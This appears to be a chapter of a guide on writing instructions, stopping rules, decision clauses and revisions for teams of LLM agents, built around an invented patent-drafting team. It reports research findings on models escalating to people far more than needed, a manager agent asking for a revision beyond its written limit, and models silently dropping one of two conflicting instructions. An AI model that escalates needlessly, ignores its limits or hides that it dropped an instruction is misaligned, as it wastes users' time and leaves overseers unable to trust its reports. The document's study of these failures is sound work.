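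Replacing one model with another can make a team ask far more or far fewer questions, even if the team's description stays the same. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight models to make predictions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan. Each prediction came with a note on how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. The model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini but 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, and 56% for Qwen3.5-9B but 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the estimate exceeded 100%, meaning that they tended to escalate even when the note suggested that the prediction was very likely right.

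The best threshold depends on two costs. Let p be the probability that the agent is right, c_w the cost of a wrong action, and c_e the cost of escalating. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w, so escalation is cheaper when

c_e < (1 − p) × c_w

which means that the agent should escalate when p is below

1 − c_e / c_w

Suppose a question takes 10 minutes of the user's time. If a mistake would take 40 minutes to repair, the agent should ask when it is less than 75% sure. If a mistake would take two working days, or 960 minutes, to repair, the threshold is about 99%.

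Stating the costs helps some models more than others. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, and counted how often they made the cheaper choice:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Costs not stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Costs stated, with more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The note helped the models by telling them how accurate the statistical rule was. Without that help, an agent has to estimate its own accuracy, and the models overestimated theirs in 66% of the cases the researchers examined. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar threshold for a weaker model that can hand a task to a stronger one, and also finds that the method depends on how well the weaker model's confidence matches its real success rate. So "escalate if you are less than 75% sure" is a doubtful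 instruction. As with questions to the user, naming the situation is safer, such as "escalate if two laboratory records disagree about the main compound."

A stronger agent may be the right choice for a difficult point of chemistry, but it has no more information than the other agents about whether the company would accept a narrower patent, so the user should still decide that.

A team of agents can escalate too often even if each agent alone would not. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) asked eight older models whether to comply with a request, refuse it or escalate it in 600 situations drawn from aviation reports, emergency records and similar sources. A single agent escalated unnecessarily in 3.79% of the cases that called for compliance or refusal. When three specialist agents examined policy, hidden harm and the need for oversight, and a fourth agent made the final choice,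 the rate rose to 28.27%.

The fourth agent sometimes followed a single specialist over the majority. When only one specialist recommended escalating, Mistral Small followed it 69.8% of the time, but it followed a lone recommendation to comply only 0.2% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B did the opposite, following a lone recommendation to comply 80.5% of the time. All three specialists were supposed to look for problems, which probably encouraged escalation. Removing the oversight specialist cut Phi-4's unnecessary escalations from 41.85% to 22.65%.

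The patent team also has two agents that look for problems, so its description should specify whether one agent's concern is enough to involve the user. It probably is if the concern is about an untested compound in the main claim, but the patent agent can decide on the wording of the abstract.

### Writing a stopping rule

A team may fail to stop because its instructions allow it to finish only when it succeeds. In one conversation in Cemri and colleagues' data, an agent correctly pointed out that a mathematics problem about ribbon and gift bows gave neither the amount of ribbon nor the size of the bows. Its partner told it to continue, and did so again when the agent repeated that it needed more information. The researchers' clearer prompt for this pair solves this by allowing the answer "None" when data are missing.

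*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops without an effective limit and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. In one of these loops, the program called the model again whenever the model's output requested another web search, and nothing else limited the repetition. The search could find only loops that are visible in the code and missed agents that keep talking without making progress, so the count doesn't show that endless loops are rare.

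Two of the paper's points also apply to plain-language instructions. "Stop when the application is good enough" depends on a model's output, so it needs a second condition that sets a limit. That limit also has to cover every step that can repeat. A rule that the scientist may return the application only twice still lets the patent agent and the chemist ask each other questions forever.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a team stop when any of five things happens: a check confirms that the work meets its goal, the team reaches a maximum number of steps, it uses up its budget, the last few steps change nothing, or an error makes further work pointless. Only the first counts as success, and the team should escalate when it stops making progress. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) adds that a person should approve anything irreversible.

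Lack of progress is the hardest of these to recognise. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) states that teams of a writer and a critic almost always stop after a fixed number of rounds. Shrivastava instead stops them when successive drafts no longer differ much in meaning and their measured quality has stopped rising. The second condition matters because the business reports changed little between drafts while their hedging increased. An author who cannot measure quality can use a cruder rule, such as "stop if a revision changes no claim and answers no open comment."

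Agents don't always respect a written limit. The managers in the business-report experiment had instructions to send work back at most twice and then move on. In three of the 20 runs where the manager used both revisions, it asked for a third, which the software blocked. If the software has a setting that limits the number of turns or the cost, the author should use it as well.

### A decision clause for the patent team

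"The clinical research scientist has the final say" names a decider but leaves out what happens if the scientist is absent or keeps asking for changes. A fuller clause could be:

1. The clinical research scientist approves the application if every claim has a supporting passage, every comment has a reply and no section is missing. Read all the comments first.
2. If the application fails one of these checks, the scientist returns it to the patent agent and names the fault. The team may use two returns in total.
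3. If two agents still disagree after one reply each, and no record settles the point, the patent agent uses the narrower wording and lists the other under "Open points". If neither wording is narrower, the patent agent chooses and lists both.
4. If the scientist has not answered ten minutes after receiving a draft, the chemist takes over the scientist's powers for the rest of the work. If the chemist does not answer within ten minutes either, the patent agent ends the work.
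5. The patent agent also ends the work when the scientist or the chemist approves the application, when it still fails a check after two returns, or when 90 minutes have passed.
6. The patent agent then sends the user the application, marked "approved" or "not approved", with the open points. Nobody sends further messages to the team. Only the user may file the application.

This wording puts the scientist in charge of approving work or sending it back, settles deadlocks mostly by a rule, and lets the patent agent end the work only under stated conditions. Before running the team, the author can test the wording by imagining difficult situations and checking that each has exactly one next step, much as Dang and colleagues did with the telephone standards.

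The patent agent and the chemist have each replied once and are deadlocked over whether to claim the whole family of compounds. The laboratory records confirm how many compounds were tested, but how much the company should claim can't be decided from them, so the narrower wording goes into the application and the wider wording under "Open points". The scientist can still approve the application, because the first rule requires a reply to every comment, not agreement with it. However, a user who ignores the open points may file a narrower patent than the company wanted.

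**An absent decider.** The scientist returns the application once and then stops answering. If the scientist doesn't answer within ten minutes of receiving the next draft, the chemist becomes the decider and has one return left. Without the words "in total", the chemist might start again with two returns. Without "for the rest of the work", the team would have two deciders if the scientist came back. The rule also depends on the patent agent being able to tell the time. If it can't, the author needs a timer in the software.

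**An endless review.** The scientist can keep asking for a more persuasive description but can't return the application for that reason, because persuasiveness is not one of the three checks. If claim 7 still has no supporting passage after two returns, the work ends and the user receives an application marked "not approved". If the patent agent and the chemist keep asking each other about a test result, the work ends at the 90-minute limit, because their questions don't count as returns.

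## Tracing an unexpected output to a missing instruction

Imagining difficult situations reveals only the gaps an author thinks of. Others show up when the team runs and returns something the author did not want. The author can then trace the result back to the description in four steps:

1. Write down what is wrong with the output as a fact that anyone could check, such as "The main claim covers compounds that the company has not tested."
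2. Follow the trace back to the first step that the author would not have chosen.
3. Ask whether the description ruled that step out. If it did, the agent disobeyed. If it did not, the description has a gap.
4. Change one sentence and run the team again, several times.

Suppose the patent team, working from its original one-line description, leaves this trace (invented):

| Step | Agent | Action |
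|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patent agent | Drafts the application with a main claim on the whole family of compounds |
| 2 | Chemist | Comments that the company has tested only two compounds |
| 3 | Patent agent | Replies that wide claims are normal and keeps the wording |
| 4 | Clinical research scientist | Corrects a dose and approves the application |
| 5 | Patent agent | Sends the user the application as final |

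Step 3 is the first unwanted step, because the author would not have let the patent agent overrule the chemist's objection. The author also would not have wanted the application approved in step 4 while that objection was open. Step 1 is acceptable, because a comment can still narrow a wide first draft. The one-line description has no merging rule, so it allowed step 3. In the formal model, 16 of the 48 procedures let whoever drafted a passage decide which comments to adopt, and the patent agent followed one of them. The author could prevent this by adding "If a comment objects that a claim covers untested compounds, use the narrower wording and list the wider one under 'Open points'."

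An author who stopped reading at step 4 might have written, "The scientist may not approve the application while an objection is open." Under that rule, the patent agent could still refuse to change the claim, and the team would be stuck.

If the description had already contained the rule about untested compounds, step 3 would have violated it. Repeating the rule would not forbid anything new. It would make more sense to move the rule into the patent agent's own brief, or to have another agent check the claims against it.

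Before concluding that an agent disobeyed an instruction, the author should check that the agent received it. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a complaint about PraisonAI, a framework for building teams of agents. Its agents kept using example.com instead of the domain the user had specified. The software had failed to pass the context from the agents' memory to their tools, so the tools used a built-in default, and rewording the instruction would not have helped.

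### Finding the step that mattered

The first unwanted step may be harmless if the team later repairs it. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the critical failure step, the earliest failure from which the agents do not recover. In one run, annotators from an earlier project had blamed a failure by a web-browsing agent. But the orchestrator had recovered from it by switching to an agent that reads files, and the run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent made up a file path. Such repairs matter because failures are common. Barke and colleagues counted 295 failures in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a general-purpose team led by an orchestrator. An author who finds an unwanted step therefore needs to read on to see whether it still affected the result.

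A failed run can have more than one decisive step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates the final symptom, where the failure becomes visible, from the decisive steps, roughly those where a correct action would have saved the run. In the patent trace, steps 3 and 4 both qualify as decisive. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) attributes a failure to the earliest step whose error caused it, which would be step 3. Fixing the earliest step is usually more useful because it gives later agents a better draft to work on.

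Much of this research tries to identify the agent at fault, which can mislead someone repairing a description. The guidelines in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) require annotators to name a single responsible agent even if no agent made an obvious mistake, and allow for "some subjectivity". But an agent that fills a gap reasonably may not have made a mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent is not always to blame. For example, an outdated search result can lead to a plausible but wrong plan, which another agent then carries out faithfully. If the cause can't be determined from the evidence, the paper recommends the verdict "unresolved". In that case, whoever maintains the description should collect more traces before adding a sentence to it.

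Barke and colleagues' annotators took an average of 20 to 24 minutes per trace, depending on the system. Their tool speeds up this work by turning tool formats, written policies and earlier steps into checks, applying them to each step, and giving the violations to a language model that picks the critical step. It located that step 75% more accurately on average than earlier methods. However, an agent that fills a gap in its instructions breaks no written rule, so this kind of tool will probably find disobedience more easily than missing instructions.

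### What the MAST taxonomy counted

The four steps are for diagnosing a single run. The best-known attempt to count the causes of failure across many bad runs is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), by Cemri and colleagues.

Six experts began with more than 150 traces from five systems, including ChatDev. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines each. The experts noted what went wrong and grouped their notes until new traces added nothing. Three of them then labelled the same five traces independently, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

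κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels two people agree on, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa was only 0.24 in the first round, so the experts rewrote their definitions. It was 0.92 and 0.84 in the next two rounds, each with five new traces, and the reported agreement of 0.88 is the average of those two values.

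The result was a list of 14 failure modes in three categories: system design (called "specification issues" in an earlier version), misalignment between agents, and task verification. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the larger collection, which reached 1,642 traces in the final version. On a few traces that people had also labelled, o1's agreement with the human labels had a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and 83% of the failures it marked matched theirs. Errors of this size make the shares of rare failure modes quite uncertain.

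Four failure modes relate to gaps in a description. The table shows their share of all labelled failures (not of all runs) in three versions of the paper.

| Failure mode | March 2025, 151 traces | April 2025, over 200 traces | Final version, 1,642 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the role | 1.6% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Not asking for clarification | 2.1% | 11.7% | 6.8% |
| Not recognising completion | 6.5% | 9.8% | 12.4% |
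| Repeating steps | 11.5% | 17.1% | 15.7% |
| First two categories together | 68.6% | 78.7% | about 77% |

The low share of failures classed as disobeying the role doesn't show that unstated roles are harmless. An agent can disobey a role only if the description states one. If two agents both start drafting because nobody named a drafter, neither has disobeyed anything, and the failure belongs in another category.

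Not asking for clarification most closely matches a missing instruction, since the agent lacked something and guessed. Its share rose more than fivefold between March and April 2025 and then fell by almost half, so it depends heavily on which systems and tasks the researchers include. Not recognising completion could result from a missing stopping rule or from agents disobeying one they had. Cemri and colleagues attribute repeated steps to rigid turn-taking, which is often set in the software.

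The systems ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, and much stronger ones have followed. Stronger models probably repeat themselves and lose track of conversations less often. Gaps could then account for a larger share of the remaining failures, even if they caused no more failures than before.

### The claim that 79% of failures come from specification and coordination

In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) say MAST's headline result is that 79% of failures come from specification and coordination "rather than from base-model limitations". The title of Hayes's article, *79% of Multi-Agent Failures Are Specification Problems*, omits coordination and attributes the whole 79% to specification.

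The number matches the sum of two categories in the April 2025 version, 41.8% for specification and 36.9% for misalignment between agents. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite it alongside the final version's 1,600 or more traces, but the sum in that version is about 77%. The two-point difference hardly matters, but the categories include failures that aren't gaps in the description, such as repeated steps, lost conversation history, and agents whose actions don't match their own reasoning. A stopping rule might have prevented some of the repetition. Even the 41.8% for specification in the April version includes 17.1 points for repeated steps.

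The categories also don't separate bad instructions from weak models. Cemri and colleagues give four possible reasons why a team fails to follow its specification: the team's design, a poor prompt, and two limitations of the model, which may misunderstand the instruction or understand it but not comply.

In the final version, not asking for clarification and not recognising completion together account for 19.2% of the labelled failures. Counting repeated steps as well raises the share to 34.9%. The share caused by missing instructions could be lower, because some teams ignored a stopping rule they had, or higher, because some checks may have been missed because the description named no checker. The MAST data therefore neither support nor rule out the claim that most failures come from missing instructions.

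### Other counts of failures

Barke and colleagues come closer to separating missing instructions from disobedience, because they give each failed run a single main cause. Of their 170 failed runs, about 41 (24%) failed because an agent didn't follow its instructions or plan, and about 21 (12%) because the agent lacked information about what the user wanted. This lack of information caused a third of the failures of a single agent serving retail customers, 19% of those of a team diagnosing cloud outages, and none of the other 89. The category may leave out agents that guessed without saying so, since it covers agents that could not complete the task for lack of information. An agent that wrongly assumed it could approve the work would probably fall into a different category.

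Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 failed debates in which agents discussed exam questions, programming problems and similar tasks. They could label a debate with more than one kind of failure. In 94.9% of the debates the agents failed to correct a mistake, and 83.4% had a problem with how the agents reached agreement or made the decision. The researchers also compared teams that differed in only one respect. Giving agents explicit roles, such as sceptic or verifier, had no detectable effect on failures. Letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

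The result on roles provides little evidence about responsibilities, because every agent in these debates worked on the same answer and the roles mostly gave them different perspectives. The debates also used open-weight models, some as small as Llama 3.2 3B.

Pitre and colleagues also found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 successful debates. Reasoning errors appeared in about 35% of both successful and failed debates, whereas premature agreement appeared in 20% of the successful ones and 71% of the failed ones. The two groups were labelled with different prompts, so only large differences are meaningful. An author can make the same kind of comparison between runs. If the patent agent also overruled the chemist in runs that produced good results, step 3 probably did not cause the bad one.

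Rehman and colleagues filtered 22,848 closed GitHub problem reports from 21 open-source projects down to 944 that concerned teams of agents. The largest category, at 22.0%, was orchestration and execution, which includes failed handovers and endless loops. Role issues made up only 3.8%, and communication issues 2.6%.

Those role issues differ from role problems in a team description. Of the 36 reports, 30 concerned failures to assign a role, such as a program that stopped because its compatibility score for a role was too low. The other six concerned wrong role labels in logs or chat histories. Someone who forgot to name a drafter in their own prompt would seldom report it as a fault in the framework. The 3.8% is therefore a poor measure of how often missing roles spoil a run, but the study does show that an odd step can come from the software.

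### When a clearer instruction does not help

Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev to write "a standard wordle game" with a daily five-letter word for players to guess. The program used a small, fixed list of words. The researchers then asked for a game "without having a fixed word bank" that randomly selects a new word each day. ChatDev still used a fixed list, and the new program had additional errors, such as accepting invalid input.

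With the first prompt, the fixed list arguably resulted from a missing instruction, because a program can choose a daily word from a list. The second prompt ruled out a fixed list, so using one again violated the instruction. Cemri and colleagues conclude that the failure came from the way ChatDev interprets specifications rather than from an unclear request. That is plausible, and their changes to ChatDev's role prompts and order of work raised its success rate. But the second request may also have been hard to fulfil, because a program without a fixed list needs another source of real words, and the quoted instruction doesn't name one. The new errors could also be ordinary variation between runs.

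A clarification that fails is still useful to the author. If the agents do what a clear sentence forbids, the author should next check whether they received the sentence, whether they can follow it, and whether the software should enforce it.

### Rerunning the team with the new sentence

A single good run after a change is weak evidence that the change helped. If the team succeeded a third of the time before, the next run has a one-in-three chance of success even if the new sentence does nothing. Three successes in a row would happen by luck only about 4% of the time. But if the team already succeeded 80% of the time, three in a row would happen by luck about half the time.

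A better test runs both versions of the description equally often on the same job. Suppose the old description succeeds in 10 of 30 runs and the new one in 19 of 30. The success rates are p₁ = 0.333 and p₂ = 0.633, so the gain is 30 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gain would vary by chance if the author repeated the whole test, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/30 + p₂(1 − p₂)/30) ≈ 0.123

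or 12.3 points. The approximate 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 30 ± 24 points, which runs from about 6 to 54. The sentence probably helped, but the gain could be anywhere from slight to very large.

With only ten runs of each version, and 3 and 6 successes, the gain would still be 30 points, but the interval would run from about −12 to 72. That result would not rule out that the sentence does harm. Narrowing the interval to 10 points on either side would take about 175 runs of each version, more than most authors can run.

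Testing a new description usually takes fewer runs if you count the unwanted step instead of overall success, because many other things can also spoil an application. If the patent agent overrules the chemist in 9 of 10 runs with the old description and in none of 10 with the new one, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The bad run that prompted the change should not count towards the old description's total, because the author picked it for being bad. Running the old description again is safer than reusing last month's results, since the model may have changed. The two versions should differ in only one sentence, because if the author also rewrites the chemist's brief, a gain could come from either change.

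## Revising the description without making it contradict itself

An author who traces a bad run to a missing instruction usually adds a sentence to the description. The new sentence can fix that problem but may contradict an older one.

Pan and colleagues gave an early account of this problem in April 2024. They interviewed eight people, four of whom were researchers or developers who knew such systems well and four of whom had only a basic understanding of agents. Each participant chose a task and designed a team for it in two tools that accept plain language, AutoAgents and the group chat mode of AutoGen. Participants could also ask ChatGPT for help.

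Participants often started from a model-generated plan, ran it, saw an unexpected outcome, and added what the plan had left out. After several rounds, one participant found that the text "could be lengthy and messy to read", and another that it could "sometimes even contain self-conflicts". A developer also struggled to match a result to the part of the description that produced it, which makes it hard to know which sentence to change.

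Eight interviews can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. Only one of the quoted participants mentioned self-conflicts, and the account of the interviews gives no example. The models of 2024 were much weaker than current ones, so authors may now need fewer patches, but they can still write two sentences that contradict each other.

### Four reasonable revisions

Suppose the author of the one-line patent description patches it after each of four bad runs (invented):

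| Revision | What went wrong | Sentence added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three agents edited the application and overwrote each other's work | "Only the patent agent edits the application." |
| 2 | The patent agent kept a claim on untested compounds although the chemist objected | "The patent agent always makes the changes the chemist asks for." |
| 3 | The scientist approved the application before the chemist had read it | "The scientist approves the application only after the chemist has commented." |
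| 4 | The patent agent polished the text after approval and altered a dose | "Never change the application after the scientist has approved it." |

Each sentence would have prevented the run that prompted it. But two of them conflict if the chemist comments, the scientist approves, and the chemist then notices a wrong melting point and asks for a correction. Revision 2 requires the patent agent to make the change, and revision 4 forbids it. Revision 3 makes this conflict harder to foresee. It only ensures that the chemist has commented at least once before approval, but the author may expect all the chemist's requests to arrive by then.

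The author wrote each sentence with a single bad run in mind. Revision 2 was added after a claim on untested compounds, but "always" extends it to every change the chemist might want. The "never" in revision 4 was meant to stop unrequested polishing, but it also rules out corrections. The author might have noticed the problem by rereading revision 2 while writing revision 4, but was focused on doses by then.

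As in the formal model, another added sentence can't resolve this contradiction unless it is a conflict rule.

### Why instructions accumulate

Most evidence on how people revise instructions comes from software projects, many of which keep standing instructions for coding agents in files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. These files are mostly written for one agent at a time, so they are better evidence of how authors revise than of how teams of agents respond.

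Developers add far more text to agent instruction files than they delete. *Agent READMEs* (2025) reports that the median update to a Claude Code file adds 57 words, while the median deletion is below 15 words for every type of file. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, sorted the section headings in such files into 16 topics and found more additions than deletions in all of them.

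Some additions are probably patches made after a bad run. In the same study, 48.2% of updates to GitHub Copilot's instruction files came within 14 days of an agent's pull request that had failed or needed heavy review, though the timing doesn't prove that the pull request prompted the update. Patching isn't the only source of growth, since 52.5% of updates to AGENTS.md files followed no such pull request and came with no code change.

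Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 projects. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its recorded life. People were most likely to delete an instruction soon after it was added, and less likely as it aged. If they mainly deleted outdated instructions, deletion should become more likely with age. Chakrabarti attributes the pattern to maintainers forgetting why an instruction is there and then not daring to remove it. Consistent with this explanation, people deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's.

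Chakrabarti models the chance h(a) that somebody deletes an instruction of age a, counted in updates to the file, as

h(a) ≈ e^(−ba) × s(a)

The first factor is the probability that anyone can still recover the reason for the instruction, and s(a) is the probability that the instruction is no longer needed. The fitted value of b is 0.222, so the first factor halves every 3.1 updates (ln 2 / b). It shrinks so quickly that, according to the fit, 74.5% of added instructions stay until somebody rewrites the whole file. The data can't prove that forgetting is the cause, and Chakrabarti finds some support for another explanation, that maintainers are spreading limited effort over an ever longer text.

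If the reason for an instruction has been forgotten, rediscovering it can take a lot of testing. Suppose two sentences both keep the patent agent from claiming untested compounds. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so each looks unnecessary, but if both are removed, the agent claims untested compounds again. To be certain which of n instructions the team needs, an author might have to test all 2ⁿ subsets, which is more than a million for 20 instructions.

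Rewriting a file from scratch doesn't solve the problem for long. In 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through a complete rewrite, the median number of instructions fell by 73.1%, then grew by 4.8% per update, compared with 2.8% before the rewrite.

### How often instructions clash

The number of possible clashes grows faster than the text. A description with n clauses has n(n−1)/2 pairs of clauses, so 20 clauses form 190 pairs and 40 form 780. If every pair had the same chance of clashing, doubling the number of clauses would roughly quadruple the expected number of clashes.

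*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) gives the earliest count of such inconsistencies, based on 1,262 changes to prompts inside software. A language model flagged 205 changes as possible sources of inconsistency, and the researchers confirmed 15. Eight of those had introduced directly opposed instructions. One prompt required chapters of "a meaningful length and not short" and later added "Keep it short!"

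In another prompt, a developer reduced how much code to write at a time from 400 lines to 150, but left a request for "the next 400 lines" at the end. This contradiction came from changing an existing rule rather than adding a new one, so replacing a rule is safe only if the author finds every copy of it.

Fifteen inconsistencies in 1,262 changes is a rate of only 1.2%, but the risk grows with the number of changes. If the changes were independent and nobody repaired anything, 40 changes would have a 38% chance of introducing at least one inconsistency. The true rate could be higher, since the researchers reviewed only what the model had flagged.

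Conflicts were more common in a later count of whole files. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) had a model search 100 instruction files from popular projects. It flagged 28 for conflicting instructions, and a researcher confirmed 16. One file gave two different directories for new components. Of the files with a confirmed conflict, 81% had at least 200 lines, compared with 42% of all files. Longer files have more pairs of instructions that could conflict, which alone could explain the difference, even if the people who write them are just as careful as others.

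In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) examined the standing instructions that come with the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Language models read the texts freely and produced 152 findings, but nobody recorded which were correct, so we can learn little from the total. Mason analysed only Claude Code's instructions more closely, labelling 21 problems by hand.

Four of these were direct contradictions, like the one in the patent example. A general section instructed the agent to "ALWAYS use" a to-do list, while the sections on saving code and proposing changes instructed it to "NEVER use" the list. Another 13 were rules repeated in two or three places with slightly different wording. The copies agreed at the time, but will stop agreeing as soon as somebody edits only one.

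Shanto and colleagues looked for clashes between files instead. Many projects keep separate instruction files for different coding agents, and the researchers compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic. In 62 pairs (16.1%), the guidance differed enough to change what an agent would do. In the Dawarich project, for example, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md prescribed different tools for checking code format. The researchers labelled none of the pairs contradictory.

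A team can have the same problem if each agent has its own brief. Suppose the patent agent's brief requires chemical names and the chemist's requires laboratory codes. If both agents follow their briefs, the comments will not match the application. An author therefore has to compare clauses across briefs as well as within them.

### What models do with a contradiction

Anthropic's documentation, which dos Santos and colleagues quote, warns that Claude "may pick one arbitrarily" if two rules contradict each other. Experiments on other models suggest that the choice depends on factors that someone writing the rules would be unlikely to consider, so it isn't quite arbitrary.

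Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models incompatible instructions, such as different rules for capitalising the same name. They kept the wording fixed and varied where the instructions appeared. Most models ran both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 26 configurations.

When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one followed the first, depending on the configuration. When the instructions were in separate messages, that share was 23% to 63%. Replies also usually followed the first instruction when both were in the system message, where developers typically put an agent's standing instructions.

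If an author adds each patch at the end of the description, agents may therefore keep following the older sentence. Revision 2 comes before revision 4, so a patent agent running on one of these models would probably make the chemist's late correction. Sending revision 4 as a separate message could change the outcome, even with the same wording. These percentages may not apply to long descriptions or closed models, because the test lines were short and artificial.

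Models that followed one of two conflicting instructions also rarely mentioned the conflict. In every configuration, a keyword search found a mention of it or a hedge in at most 2.92% of these replies. An author who reads only the output would usually not learn that an agent had dropped an instruction.

A team's overall results can also hide the problem. In *Diagnose, Localize, Align*, Wan, Sun and colleagues (2025) scored how well agents in four kinds of team kept to their roles, on a scale up to 5. They report that agents kept to their roles less well when a user's request contradicted their standing instructions, although their general ability was intact. The researchers then trained the models to respect the standing instructions. In one team of small Qwen models, the role score rose from 3.70 to 4.16, while accuracy on a knowledge test stayed at 58.2%. Accuracy alone would not have shown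 the improvement, and it could also fail to show a decline.

Wan and colleagues also mention conflicts between peer agents, but their conflict data cover only clashes between a standing instruction and a user's request. There has been little testing of how a team behaves when two agents of equal rank each hold to a different clause of the same description.

### Rules that settle which instruction wins

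One remedy is to give every instruction a priority number. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, using 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of priority. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7% of the tasks. A model failed a task if it broke even one instruction that took priority over a conflicting one.

On coding tasks, accuracy was between 6.8 and 24.1 points lower with 12 levels than with 6, depending on the model. Switching from ranks, where the lower number wins, to scores, where the higher number wins, lowered accuracy on coding tasks by 8.4 points for GPT-5.4 and 8.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, while some other models gained. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on coding tasks from 15.5% to 60.9%.

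Newer models have replaced all of these, and few teams need 12 levels. But none of the models Laddha and colleagues tested kept even two levels in order in at least 95% of usable replies. An author who still wants numbers should copy the rule in Zhang and colleagues' prompt that the later instruction wins a tie.

A rule for one specific kind of conflict can work much better. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects with outdated instruction files. For example, the file asked for one way of reporting messages, while all the existing code used another. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running on GPT-6 Sol, each had to add a feature. In half of the 320 runs, the user's own instructions included one extra sentence requiring the agent to follow the existing code wherever documentation and code disagree,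 and to "point out each inconsistency" in its final reply.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Code runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex CLI runs that reported the conflict | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex CLI runs that rewrote existing code to match the file | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
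| Runs that passed all tests | 89.4% | 100% |

Without the extra sentence, 90.1% of choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code nearly always noticed the disagreement but followed the file anyway, so noticing a conflict isn't enough to resolve it well. Xu and Wu attribute this to the model receiving the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, which models learn to rank lower. The extra sentence is also an instruction, so it can raise the code's rank.

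In all 40 projects, the code was right and the file was wrong. If a team had just adopted a new convention and written it into the file, the same sentence would make agents keep following the old one. An author should therefore give precedence to whichever source is more likely to be current. The experiment also tested conflicts between an instruction and the material an agent works on, not between two instructions.

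The patent team can use a similar rule for facts: "If this description and the laboratory records disagree about a fact, follow the records and list the difference under 'Open points'." The description then does no harm if it still mentions two tested compounds after the company has tested a third.

### A procedure for revising

The findings suggest the following procedure for each revision:

1. Find every clause on the same point and change those before adding a new one.
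2. State when the clause applies and what wins if it clashes with another.
3. Compare the clause with the others in pairs.
4. Have something other than the agents doing the work check the text.
5. Rerun the cases that earlier revisions fixed.

Before adding a rule, the author of a description can look for an existing one to replace. When the patent agent altered a dose after approval, the author could have searched the description for everything about changing the application, found revision 2, and replaced it instead of adding revision 4. The replacement could have read, "Before approval, the patent agent makes every correction that the chemist supports with a laboratory record. After approval, the patent agent changes the application only to correct an error of fact that the chemist reports, and the scientist then approves it again." The stopping rule has to limit this new loop of correction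 and approval too.

It also helps to record why each clause exists, in a place the agents don't read. For revision 2, the note might be "The patent agent claimed untested compounds and ignored the chemist." Chakrabarti tested such notes with a language model that had to work out a hidden set of requirements from feedback and maintain instructions for another model. After 51 rounds, the instructions written without notes were 211.3% longer than the reference set, while those written with notes were 1.4% longer. Both versions met only 44.0% of the requirements, so the notes kept the instructions short without making them less effective.

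A smaller test used real instruction files from 11 projects. The projects' own rewrites had cut the average file from 111 instructions to 27, and the share of requirements met fell from 42.1% to 37.5%. A model given notes on the reasons for the instructions, reconstructed from each project's history, cut the average file only to 92 instructions, and the share of requirements met was 44.2%. A model did the revising in both tests, so the benefit to a human author is a reasonable guess that neither test checked.

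**Stating scope and precedence.** Words such as "always", "never" and "any" are worth checking, because the author often had only one situation in mind. The replacement for revision 2 states the situation by separating changes before approval from changes after it. No author will foresee every clash, so a general rule also helps: "If two of these instructions require different things, leave the application unchanged and tell the user which two." Such a rule can help only if the agent notices the clash, and nobody seems to have tested it on a team.

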